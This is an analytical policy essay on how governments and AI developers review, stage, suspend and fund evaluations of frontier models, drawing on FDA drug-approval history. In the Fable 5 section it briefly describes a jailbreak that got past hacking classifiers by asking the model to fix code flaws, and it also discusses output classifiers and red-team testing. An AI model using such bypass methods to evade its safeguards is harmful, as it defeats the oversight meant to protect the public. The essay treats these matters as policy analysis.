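| Selected users get it, with 60% of the benefit | $80 million | $10 million | $90 million |
| Selected users get it, with 30% of the benefit | $140 million | $10 million | $150 million |

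Limited release leads to the smallest loss only if the selected users account for more than 55% of the benefit. Twenty companies will rarely account for that much, though twenty that maintain widely used software might, since everyone gains from their repairs. A slow office still does harm under limited release. If limited release lasted for the full 17.3 weeks that a model spends at the one-team office, the loss would be about three times as large as if the model were released to everyone immediately, even if the selected users accounted for 60% of the benefit.

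Limited release is easier to justify when defenders need time. In the earlier example of a model that was good at hacking, each week of delay cost $45 million and the fourth week of repairs prevented $42 million of damage, slightly less than it cost. If defenders used the model during the hold and recovered 10% of the lost benefit, a week would cost $40.5 million and the fourth week would be worthwhile. Defenders would also learn what to repair, which was an assumption in the earlier example.

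### Who gets in and what they agree to

Early access does the most good where a failure would hurt the most people. Anthropic applied roughly this test when giving access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the organisations added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet security requirements before getting access. A test like this favours large companies, and smaller rivals have to compete without the model until its general release.

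Because the model stays on the developer's computers, the developer can watch how people use it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse. During the preview of GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran automated classifiers that checked the model's output as it appeared. If a classifier detected possible misuse in hacking or biology, the system could pause the answer while a larger model read the conversation. Ordinary users can show better than evaluators how often these safeguards get in the way of legitimate work, and OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) adds that the company wanted to find this out too.

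A limited release does little to show whether criminals could get around the safeguards. A bank's security team has no reason to try, so a month without incidents among selected users is weak evidence of what will happen after a public launch. The evidence for widening access should therefore include deliberate attacks by skilled outsiders, and the developer and the office should agree on how much of this evidence they need before the limited release begins. Otherwise the developer could declare any results good enough, or the office could keep asking for more tests.

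A developer can also withdraw access from a single user. According to the White House, Mythos reached an organisation in a foreign country with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the organisation was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had revoked its access (*They screwed us*, 2026). Revoking one organisation's access was easier than withdrawing a public release would have been, but someone first had to notice the error.

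### How AIDS drugs reached patients early

The AIDS activists who protested at the FDA in 1988 wanted patients to have drugs that were still in trials and the agency to approve drugs on earlier evidence, and they got much of both. Starting in 1989, while didanosine was still in trials, the drug company Bristol-Myers gave it to patients who could not take AZT, the only approved AIDS drug. The government made such access a formal policy in 1992 and called it the parallel track. Some researchers feared that patients who could get a drug outside a trial would not join the trial, where they might receive a different treatment.

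The FDA adopted accelerated approval in December 1992. Under this rule, a company may sell a drug for a serious disease once trials show an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. For AIDS drugs this was often the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, and for cancer drugs it is usually tumour shrinkage. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients live longer or feel better, and the FDA may withdraw the approval if the trial fails or the company does not pursue it.

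The rule worked well for HIV. The FDA gave indinavir accelerated approval in 1996 after a 42-day review. Indinavir belonged to a new class of drugs that doctors combined with older ones, and American deaths from AIDS fell by almost half between 1996 and 1997. CD4 counts and the amount of virus in the blood turned out to be good predictors of survival.

### Cancer drugs whose benefit nobody confirmed

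Tumour shrinkage has been a less reliable guide. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017 for at least five years. Confirmatory trials showed that 20 of them (43%) helped patients live longer or better. Yet the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, at least nine of them without such evidence. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still unresolved. Some of the unproven drugs may well help patients, since many trials measured only how long a tumour took to grow again.

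Many confirmatory trials are also late. In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022), the health department's inspector general counted 278 accelerated approvals since 1992. Of these, 104 had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its planned completion date.

A company has little reason to hurry the confirmatory trial, because it can sell the drug until the trial ends and may have to stop if the result is bad. Patients have little reason to enrol, since their doctors can already prescribe the drug. A failed trial also doesn't automatically take a drug off the market. The FDA approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, and the agency proposed withdrawal in 2020. The manufacturer asked for a hearing, which took place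 two years later, and the FDA withdrew the approval in April 2023. Women continued to take the drug in the four years between the trial result and the withdrawal.

In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval. Companies must now report on progress every 180 days, and failing to pursue the trial with due diligence is a violation of the law. Congress also replaced the old hearing with a shorter procedure, in which the company gets written notice and reasons, a meeting with the commissioner or a deputy, and a written appeal. Requiring the trial to be under way before approval is probably the most useful of these measures, because a company that has already enrolled patients cannot put off starting and the FDA doesn't have to threaten it.

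During a limited release, the developer wants wider access and will usually hurry to produce the evidence an AI office has asked for. Once the model is on general sale, the developer has little reason to finish a promised test. The office should therefore get the important evidence before the general release, and set an automatic penalty for failing to deliver anything it leaves until later. For example, access to the model's hacking features could lapse on a fixed date unless the developer had delivered the results.

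### Emergency authorisation during COVID-19

Since 2004 the FDA has also been able to authorise a product during a declared emergency if it "may be effective" and its likely benefits outweigh its risks. This is a much lower standard than the one for approval, and the agency can revoke an authorisation by letter, without first holding a hearing.

On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for some hospital patients with COVID-19. It revoked the authorisation 79 days later, after trials had found no benefit. The reversal was quick largely because British researchers had already enrolled thousands of patients in a trial that compared the drug with ordinary care. If the FDA had waited for the manufacturers to organise a trial, patients would probably have kept taking the drug for much longer.

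The FDA had a worse experience with blood tests for antibodies. In March 2020 it let companies sell them without authorisation as long as they checked the accuracy themselves and notified the agency. The condition was reasonable, but nobody verified the companies' results. Scores of tests reached the market, many of them inaccurate, and in May the FDA told companies to apply for authorisation within days.

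In October 2020, over the White House's objections, the FDA published a demanding condition for vaccine manufacturers, asking for a median of two months of safety data after the last dose. Pfizer applied on 20 November and received its authorisation on 11 December. The requirement delayed authorisation by some weeks in the middle of a pandemic, which was a serious drawback. But because every company knew the requirement beforehand, officials could not easily waive it for a favourite, and the public had some reason to believe that officials had not chosen the date for political reasons.

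### Anthropic limits Mythos Preview

Anthropic made the first big limited release of 2026 on its own initiative. On 7 April it announced that Mythos Preview would go only to selected organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

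The evidence came from Anthropic's own tests, in which the model had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models before long and wanted to give defenders a head start.

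The partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by early June, when Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. By then Anthropic thought that checking and repairing flaws limited progress more than finding them did, so inviting still more organisations to search would not have made software safer at the same rate. It had admitted about 200 organisations and no others had access, although it thought that hundreds of thousands would probably need such tools.

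The public waited nine weeks, until 9 June, for Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards. A week before that launch, Anthropic had written that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. It may have meant that the work was unfinished, but its announcements did not show what evidence had changed during that week. The unrestricted line is still closed to the public. In October Anthropic divided access for security professionals into three tiers, and in November it offered Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it had vetted.

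### The government limits GPT-5.6

The White House asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that the requests came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and that this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. A source said the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested it.

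OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and had expected that it might have to stagger the launch. It had not expected the government to approve each customer or to limit the first group to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo obtained by The Information that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". In practice, OpenAI sent customers' names and the government gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). They also report that critics worry officials could favour some companies over others without published criteria or a way to appeal.

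OpenAI's evidence suggested the model was less dangerous than the government feared. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol, the strongest of the three versions, found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete one on its own. OpenAI had also spent more than 700,000 hours of computing on automated attempts to break its safeguards. But it conceded that such tests can't cover every way people might combine a model with other tools, and gave this as one reason for a phased release. Reuters reported that Altman publicly called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" but objected to the government choosing the customers. The two positions are consistent, since officials can test a model without knowing who its first twenty users are.

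CAISI did the testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official denied that the government had given any permission. In Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after going back and forth with the administration, and called its technical abilities "impressive". OpenAI did not list the changes, so it is hard to say whether they justified the 13-day wait.

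The restriction hurt users, but GPT-5.5 remained on sale throughout, which limited their loss. One early tester, the head of the chatbot company T3 Chat, joked that he "started to go insane" when he lost access. The restriction also covered Terra, the middle version, which OpenAI said performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price. Terra got better at hacking tasks when it had more time to reason, but withholding it probably improved security less than withholding Sol did, and businesses kept paying twice as much for GPT-5.5 in the meantime.

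### Fable 5 goes offline for 19 days

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has additional classifiers that block requests related to hacking. Anthropic launched Fable to the public on 9 June. The US government, AISI and private testers had already spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

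Two days later Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, called administration officials to report how its researchers had got past the safeguards. At least five other companies also raised concerns. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes what followed. On the morning of 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to Anthropic, the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and did not describe the threat. A letter from Lutnick, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut out everyone, and users lost Fable by about 10 p.m.

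The government had several reasons. According to Reuters, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. One official wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which could take a few weeks. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, considered the jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon work, and said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out this position alongside the company's. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and not on a phone call. When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to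 CAISI.

A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the matter. Anthropic mainly objected that the report showed nothing dangerous. The technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. In later tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the report's one working demonstration of an attack. Anthropic also argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who agreed that the response was out of proportion.

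Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but an evaluator with the report could have checked the main result in an afternoon by giving the same requests to models already on sale. The letter included no such comparison. Officials also had a fair point, because on 12 June they could not have known how serious the jailbreak was, and they say the company dismissed it instead of pausing access while someone assessed it.

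On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming and passes them to a weaker model. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. If they thought the old safeguards were that strong, there was little reason to suspend the model for so long.

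Fable had reached hundreds of millions of people. They and Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access within hours, though they could still use Anthropic's other models. In return, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff to work beside government evaluators. Anthropic named no penalty for breaking these promises, but the threat of restriction acts as one, though a very blunt one. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau can restrict a model if they don't cooperate.

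### Limited releases since September

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages from 3 September, this time because of the company's own rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had slowed work on the model in August because it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety framework. Further tests confirmed that Astra had reached that level.

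OpenAI released Astra first to organisations in Daybreak, its programme for approved defenders, and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It limited the strongest hacking features to a small group of testers. Users complained about the staggered rollout, and Altman apologised, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

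Restricting a model's features may deprive the public of less than restricting who can use it. A company that wants help with its tax return loses nothing if the model refuses to break into a network. But the developer then has to distinguish accurately between permitted and restricted work, and OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might flag legitimate activity as misuse (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Those errors affect defenders most, because their requests look most like an attacker's.

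### When a limited release saves reviewers' time

A limited release can save evaluators work if users report problems that evaluators would otherwise have to look for. An evaluator can easily miss a dangerous behaviour that appears once in a thousand attempts. But if 20 companies each make 1,000 requests a day, the behaviour will occur about 20 times on the first day, and the office only has to make sure that somebody notices and reports it.

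The saving depends on testing the product the public will get. Mythos Preview's users searched for flaws in software, which Fable's classifiers block, so nine weeks of their work could show little about whether those classifiers worked. OpenAI's preview was a better test of safeguards because its users had the safeguards OpenAI was preparing for the wider launch.

Approving customers one at a time adds work. Suppose the one team at the invented office also had to approve 20 customers for each of its ten models a year, and each approval took half a day. That would add ten working days per model, or 20 weeks a year, to its 40 weeks of reviews. The total would exceed the 52 weeks in a year, so the team's queue would grow without limit. If the office checked the same 20 organisations once a year and let them try every model, the approvals would take two weeks a year instead of 20.

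Evaluators are also the wrong people to vet customers. A security researcher who can test whether a model can break into a telecom company's network isn't trained to find out who owns the company, which is work for a background investigator. An office could assign the vetting to other staff, or it could publish the entry requirements, let developers apply them, and check a sample. Developers would sometimes admit the wrong customer, but they would have a strong reason not to repeat the mistake if the office could close the preview for a serious breach.

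### A procedure for taking a model back

The FDA took four years to withdraw Makena after its trial failed, while the Commerce Department withdrew Fable 5 in about a day. A review office needs to be able to suspend a hosted model almost as fast as the department did, and to find out quickly whether the suspension was right.

The procedure should begin with a published trigger. Anthropic has been drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack then takes, and how easily other people could discover it. An office could adopt a scale like this and name the score at which it will suspend a model. It should not leave the scoring to the developer, because the developer would lose revenue if the score were high.

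Officials often have to act before anyone has confirmed the score. If a serious jailbreak at the invented office would cause $500 million of damage a week and the model brings $50 million of benefit a week, a suspension is worthwhile if the report has at least a 10% chance of being right. This low threshold favours suspending first. But a day or two of tests may show that the chance is far higher or lower, and the suspension should end if it is below 10%. A two-day suspension would cost about $14 million, compared with $136 million for one as long as Fable's.

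The official may order the suspension by telephone, as with a clinical hold on a drug trial, but the developer should get written reasons within a day, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce the problem. If part of the evidence is secret, the office can show it to the developer's staff who have security clearances. The official should also have to choose the narrowest measure that removes the danger, such as blocking one kind of request. The Commerce Department had no such choice under export law. Rozenshtein doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export, and notes that controls of this kind can shut out the foreign researchers a company needs to fix the fault.

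Each suspension should end after seven days unless the official renews it in writing, with test results. The office would then have to justify a longer suspension, which is reasonable once the model has passed a review and people rely on it. A short limit would also have forced an earlier answer about Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick cited only an evaluation of the risks "now presented" when he withdrew the controls, and that it was not clear what had changed.

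The developer should be able to appeal to a panel whose members took no part in the decision, can see all the evidence and must rule within a week. The suspension should stay in force during the appeal. The drug Makena remained on sale throughout its manufacturer's appeal, which gave the company a good reason to prolong it. A suspended developer has the opposite incentive and will want a quick hearing, so the office needs to appoint the panel and clear its members to read secret evidence before the first case arises.

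## Paying for evaluators

A second evaluation team would cut the average wait at the hypothetical office from 13 weeks to less than one. Somebody has to pay for that team, even in weeks when it has nothing to review. In American drug approval, the companies seeking approval pay most of the cost of review.

### The bargain of 1992

In the late 1980s, the FDA took a median of 29 months to decide on an application to sell a drug, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2008). The agency blamed a shortage of reviewers and estimated that each month of delay cost a manufacturer $10 million. For over 20 years, it had wanted to charge companies for reviews. The industry had generally opposed this because it feared the money would go into the Treasury without speeding up reviews.

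The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 addressed that fear. Companies would pay fees that the FDA could spend only on reviewing drugs, and in return the agency would work to published time goals. The main goal for 1997 was to decide on nine in ten applications within a year, or within six months for priority drugs. The first application fee was about $100,000. By the FDA's figure for the cost of delay, a company would recover the fee if its review ended seven hours sooner.

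Congress also had to keep paying its share. The FDA may collect and spend the fees only if its ordinary budget and its spending of tax money on drug review both stay at or above earlier levels, adjusted for inflation. These conditions are known as triggers.

The triggers are now easy to meet. In fiscal year 2025, Congress gave the FDA $3.52 billion for salaries and expenses, and the minimum was $1.59 billion, according to the agency's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. Congress could have cut that budget by more than half without stopping the fees. The minimum for drug review itself is tighter, at $288 million against actual spending of $399 million. The FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan* warns that when Congress doesn't cover inflation and pay rises, the agency may cut other activities to keep drug review spending above its minimum.

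### What the fees bought

Approval times fell quickly. The table gives the median number of months from submission to approval.

| Year of approval | Priority drugs | Standard drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 20.5 | 26.9 |
| 1997 | 6.4 | 15.0 |
| 2006 | 6.0 | 13.0 |

Since 1997 the fees have also paid for meetings with companies before they apply, so some of the later improvement may reflect work that moved to an earlier stage. But most of the fall came before 1997.

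The agency attributes the fall to the reviewers it hired. Its drug review programme used about 1,300 staff-years in 1992 and 5,153 in fiscal 2025. The fees brought in $329 million over the first five years and $1.46 billion in 2025 alone, when they paid for 77% of the programme's $1.76 billion cost.

The number of reviewers seems to have affected approval times more than the source of their salaries. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues, 2003) analysed approvals from before and after the law and found that more staff meant faster approval, whether companies or taxpayers paid for them. Congress could presumably have achieved much the same by spending more tax money, but for decades it had not done so.

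A company now pays $4,600,753 to submit a drug application that includes clinical data, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. It also pays $416,857 a year for each approved product, up to five per application. In 2025 the FDA received the equivalent of 68 full application fees and granted waivers or exceptions for another 51, mostly for drugs against rare diseases. A small business pays no fee for its first application.

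### Whether faster approval was worth it

Philipson, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, tried to weigh the gains from the law against the harm. They estimated how much sooner the law brought drugs to market and, like Peltzman, inferred the drugs' value from their sales. They put the combined gain to patients and companies at $14 billion to $31 billion. The range is wide partly because the result depends on how much of a patented drug's value its manufacturer can keep. If a year of life is valued at $100,000, the gain is equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years.

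To estimate the harm, they looked at drugs that companies submitted during the law's first ten years and later withdrew for safety reasons. They put the loss at no more than 56,000 years of life, so even their lowest estimate of the gain is two and a half times the loss.

That limit covers only withdrawn drugs, so it leaves out patients whom a drug injured before the FDA added a warning, if the drug stayed on sale. The calculation also has the same weakness as Peltzman's, because sales can be high for drugs that do little good. And if Carpenter and his co-authors are right about staffing, the result measures the value of having enough reviewers, however a government pays for them. That makes it more relevant to AI, where the method of payment is still undecided.

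### Whether the fees made the FDA serve the industry

*The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (Vogt and Randall, 2002) records critics' long-standing argument that the FDA sped up reviews at the expense of safety. The charge is both that a company's money buys a lenient verdict and that the industry's money changes what the agency works on.

The fee's design makes it unlikely that a company can buy approval. A company pays when it applies and doesn't get the money back if the FDA rejects the drug. The agency pools the fees, so no reviewer's salary depends on a particular applicant.

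Studies of drug safety give mixed results. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that 3.1% of the drugs approved in the years before the law were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.5% of those approved in the years after. With so few withdrawals, chance could easily explain the difference. Mary Olson's *The Risk We Bear* (2008) found that faster reviews were associated with more reports of serious side effects, while Grabowski and Wang's *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (2008) found no significant link. Doctors report side effects voluntarily and miss many of them, so neither result is decisive. The studies of goal dates raise a separate worry about deadlines, but an agency could have deadlines without fees.

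In the inspector general's 2003 survey, 18% of the reviewers who responded had felt pressure to recommend approving a drug despite their doubts about it. The figure is worrying, but nobody ran the same survey before 1992, when the fees began, so it can't show whether the fees increased the pressure.

There is better evidence that the industry's money changed what the agency worked on. Companies wanted quick decisions, and at first the law let the FDA spend their fees on little else. Congress first allowed fees to pay for monitoring the side effects of drugs already on sale in 2002, and then only for three years after approval. It removed the time limit in 2007. The industry also helps negotiate the goals each time the law is up for renewal. If AI developers negotiated a similar law, they would probably be more willing to pay for fast reviews than for tests after release. Congress should reserve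 money for those tests from the start.

### How the 2025 cuts tested the system

The law must be renewed every five years, and Congress can leave this until the last minute. President Biden signed the most recent renewal on 30 September 2022, the day the old law expired. The current version expires on 30 September 2027, and the FDA must send Congress its recommendations for the next one by 15 January, according to *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump.

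Fee money is harder for Congress to divert than an annual appropriation, but the Trump administration's staff cuts in 2025 showed how little this protects the reviewers themselves. The health department announced that the cuts would spare drug reviewers, but it did not promise to replace those who left. The administration had also frozen federal hiring, and the FDA filled only 24 of the 82 new drug review posts it had expected to fill that year.

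The total number of staff-years still rose in 2025, from 5,001 to 5,153. But this measure counts approved leave as time worked, so it may include people on paid leave who were about to lose their jobs. In the FDA's main drug centre the number fell slightly. The agency expects to spend 6% less of its fee money on salaries in 2026 than in 2025. If average pay rises by 4%, as it did in 2025, that money will pay for about 10% less staff time than in 2025.

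Meanwhile, the companies kept paying fees, and the FDA had $414 million unspent in September 2025. It forecast that it would have $601 million a year later. The law limits the reserve to 14 weeks of operating costs, so the agency expected to have to lower its fees. The application fee fell by 1.7% for fiscal 2027. Lachman Consultants (2026) suggested that the staff cuts might be one reason, along with a recovery in the number of paying applicants.

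In June 2025, KalVista Pharmaceuticals announced that the FDA would miss its goal date for deciding on the company's drug for a rare swelling disease because of a heavy workload and limited resources. The approval came about two weeks late. One late decision doesn't establish a trend, but the agency was short of resources even though it had hundreds of millions of dollars in unspent fees.

The proposed renewal would set aside enough money to return the programme to its 2025 staffing. The FDA couldn't spend that money on anything else, but it wouldn't have to hire anyone. A law for an AI office could set a minimum number of evaluators as well as a minimum budget. If the law also required the office to refund developers when the number of evaluators fell below the minimum, the office would lose money by leaving posts empty.

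The renewal would also set fees to serve industrial policy. A company would pay half the usual application fee if its application included data from an early trial it started in the United States after October 2027, and foreign small businesses would lose their fee waiver. Neither change would reduce the cost of a review. An AI fee could attract similar additions, such as a discount for developers that build data centres in favoured states.

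### What governments spend on AI testing

CAISI's budget is much smaller by comparison. According to IFP, Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026, brought the total to about $15 million a year. The loan period ended in September, and in November ABC News reported the centre's allocation as $10 million a year. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 per technical employee, that would pay for 28 people, with almost nothing left for computers. The America First Policy Institute counted 20 to 30 full-time staff in March.

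ABC News reported that the British institute's budget is eight times as large as its American counterpart's, which would put it at about $80 million a year. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of total government spending.

For fiscal 2027 the White House asked Congress for $27 million for the centre, of which $16 million would expand its work, including rapid tests of new models. The request is close to IFP's estimate of $26 million for a minimal centre, which could run basic tests and write basic standards. IFP thinks a centre able to do everything the administration has asked of it would need $84 million.

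| What the $84 million would pay for | Cost a year |
|---|---|
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring the field and running tests | $13.7 million |
| Sharing results and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million |
| Management, support staff, computing, contracts and overhead | about $32 million |

Others have asked for similar amounts. The America First Policy Institute wants $50–100 million a year, and Sexton wants at least $100 million, the sum in the amendment that Obernolte withdrew. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set the centre up. The plan includes a computing facility secure enough to keep out foreign governments, so that the centre could hold copies of the most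 sensitive models. Some tests require direct access to a model's weights, and a centre without such a facility would have to skip those tests or run them on the developer's computers.

The administration could find some of the money without waiting for Congress. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and IFP estimates that its managers can redirect roughly 70% of it. Moving about 7% of the account would raise CAISI's funding from $10 million to $84 million, at the expense of NIST's other laboratories. IFP also backs a bill to create a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work. That might suit fellowships, but developers who funded evaluations of their own models could stop giving after a bad result.

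### How large a fee would be

Suppose an office had the $84 million that IFP recommends and reviewed 30 models a year. If developers' fees covered the full amount, each review would cost $2.8 million, about three-fifths of the fee for a drug application. In the earlier example of a model worth waiting for, each week of delay cost the public an expected $45 million, so the fee equals the expected cost of about ten hours of delay.

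A developer may lose less from a delay than the public does, but a company about to launch a leading model would probably still pay $2.8 million to avoid a wait of several weeks. A start-up whose model would earn $500,000 a week might not, because the fee would exceed five weeks of revenue.

Much of the $84 million has little to do with any one review. Monitoring the field and running tests would cost $13.7 million, or about $460,000 for each of the 30 models. The rest would pay for support staff and for work such as writing tests that the office would use on many models. There is a good case for charging each developer for the tests on its own model and funding the rest from other sources.

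A fee that covered all the office's costs would also be unreliable. If only 15 developers submitted models one year, the office would lose half its income but still have to pay its staff. The number of drug applications for which fees were paid fell by almost as much, from the equivalent of 81 in 2019 to 45 in 2022.

The FDA deals with this by raising only 20% of its fee income from applications and 80% from annual charges on products already on sale. In fiscal 2024, its application fees were 25% below forecast, but its annual charges were above forecast, and the total was almost exactly as forecast. If the AI office did the same, it would charge $560,000 per review and collect $67 million through a yearly levy. A fall from 30 reviews to 15 would then cost it 10% of its income instead of 50%.

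Charging by the review has another drawback, which doesn't appear in the FDA's figures. An office can keep waits short only if its evaluators are sometimes idle. With two teams and ten models a year, the hypothetical office pays for 104 weeks of team time and uses 40, so the fee for each four-week review would have to cover more than ten weeks. An official under pressure to lower the fee would be tempted to dismiss the second team, which would bring back the 13-week wait.

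### Five sources of money

Governments can pay for evaluators from taxes, charge a fee for each review or impose a levy on large developers. They can also leave each developer to hire its own evaluator, or require developers to pay into a common fund that chooses the evaluators.

| Source | Independence from the developer | Stability | Response to a surge in models | Burden on small developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
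| Taxes | High | Low if legislators set the budget every year | Slow | None |
| Fee per review | Fairly high if the fee doesn't depend on the verdict | Low | Income rises with the work | High without discounts |
| Levy on large developers | Fairly high if the law sets the amount | High | Needs a reserve | None |
| Direct payment | Low | Low | Quick if evaluators are free | High |
| Pooled fund | High if developers can't choose the evaluator | High if payment is compulsory | Quick with contracts already in place | Depends on who pays in |

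Direct payment is the easiest to set up, and developers already hire evaluators this way. Anthropic, for example, has partnered with the consultancy Accenture to build an evaluation practice. But an evaluator may avoid upsetting a customer it hopes to keep. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Many securities built on risky mortgages received top ratings and then collapsed.

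Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, found that under this system auditors regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. The researchers changed the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories. Auditors were assigned to them at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone would repeat some of their measurements. These auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

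This is the best evidence for a pooled fund, though the repeated measurements may have mattered as much as the new method of payment. A second laboratory can remeasure a chimney fairly cheaply, but repeating a month of work on an AI model costs far more, so an office could check only a small sample of evaluations.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund with its own administrator, in which neither developers nor evaluators would have a say. Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a test plan. The administrator would reject technically weak or insecure bids before comparing prices. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but couldn't pick a replacement. The fund would pay for completed stages of work, and never more for a favourable result or a longer list of failures. A bonus for each failure would give evaluators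 a reason to report trivial ones.

Taking bids for every evaluation would be slow. If choosing an evaluator took two weeks, that would use up almost half of a 30-day review period. The administrator could instead sign yearly contracts with several evaluators and assign each new model to whichever qualified team was free. It would have to pay them to keep some time open so that reviews could start promptly, just as a government office would need some idle weeks.

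The fund also needs payments that a developer can't stop. Kalkar and colleagues describe the trust that Meta set up for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Meta put in $130 million for the first six years, and the trust, not the company, holds the board members' contracts. But the board still relies on Meta to add more money. By contrast, publicly traded American companies must by law help fund the board that oversees their auditors, and they face legal action if they don't pay.

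A levy on large AI developers would have few payers. If six companies shared the $67 million equally, each would pay about $11 million, or 13% of the office's whole budget. Losing one company, through bankruptcy or a lawsuit against the levy, would hurt the office far more than losing one drug manufacturer hurts the FDA. Six companies could also negotiate together very effectively. The law should therefore fix the formula, perhaps as a share of revenue, so that the office has nothing to negotiate.

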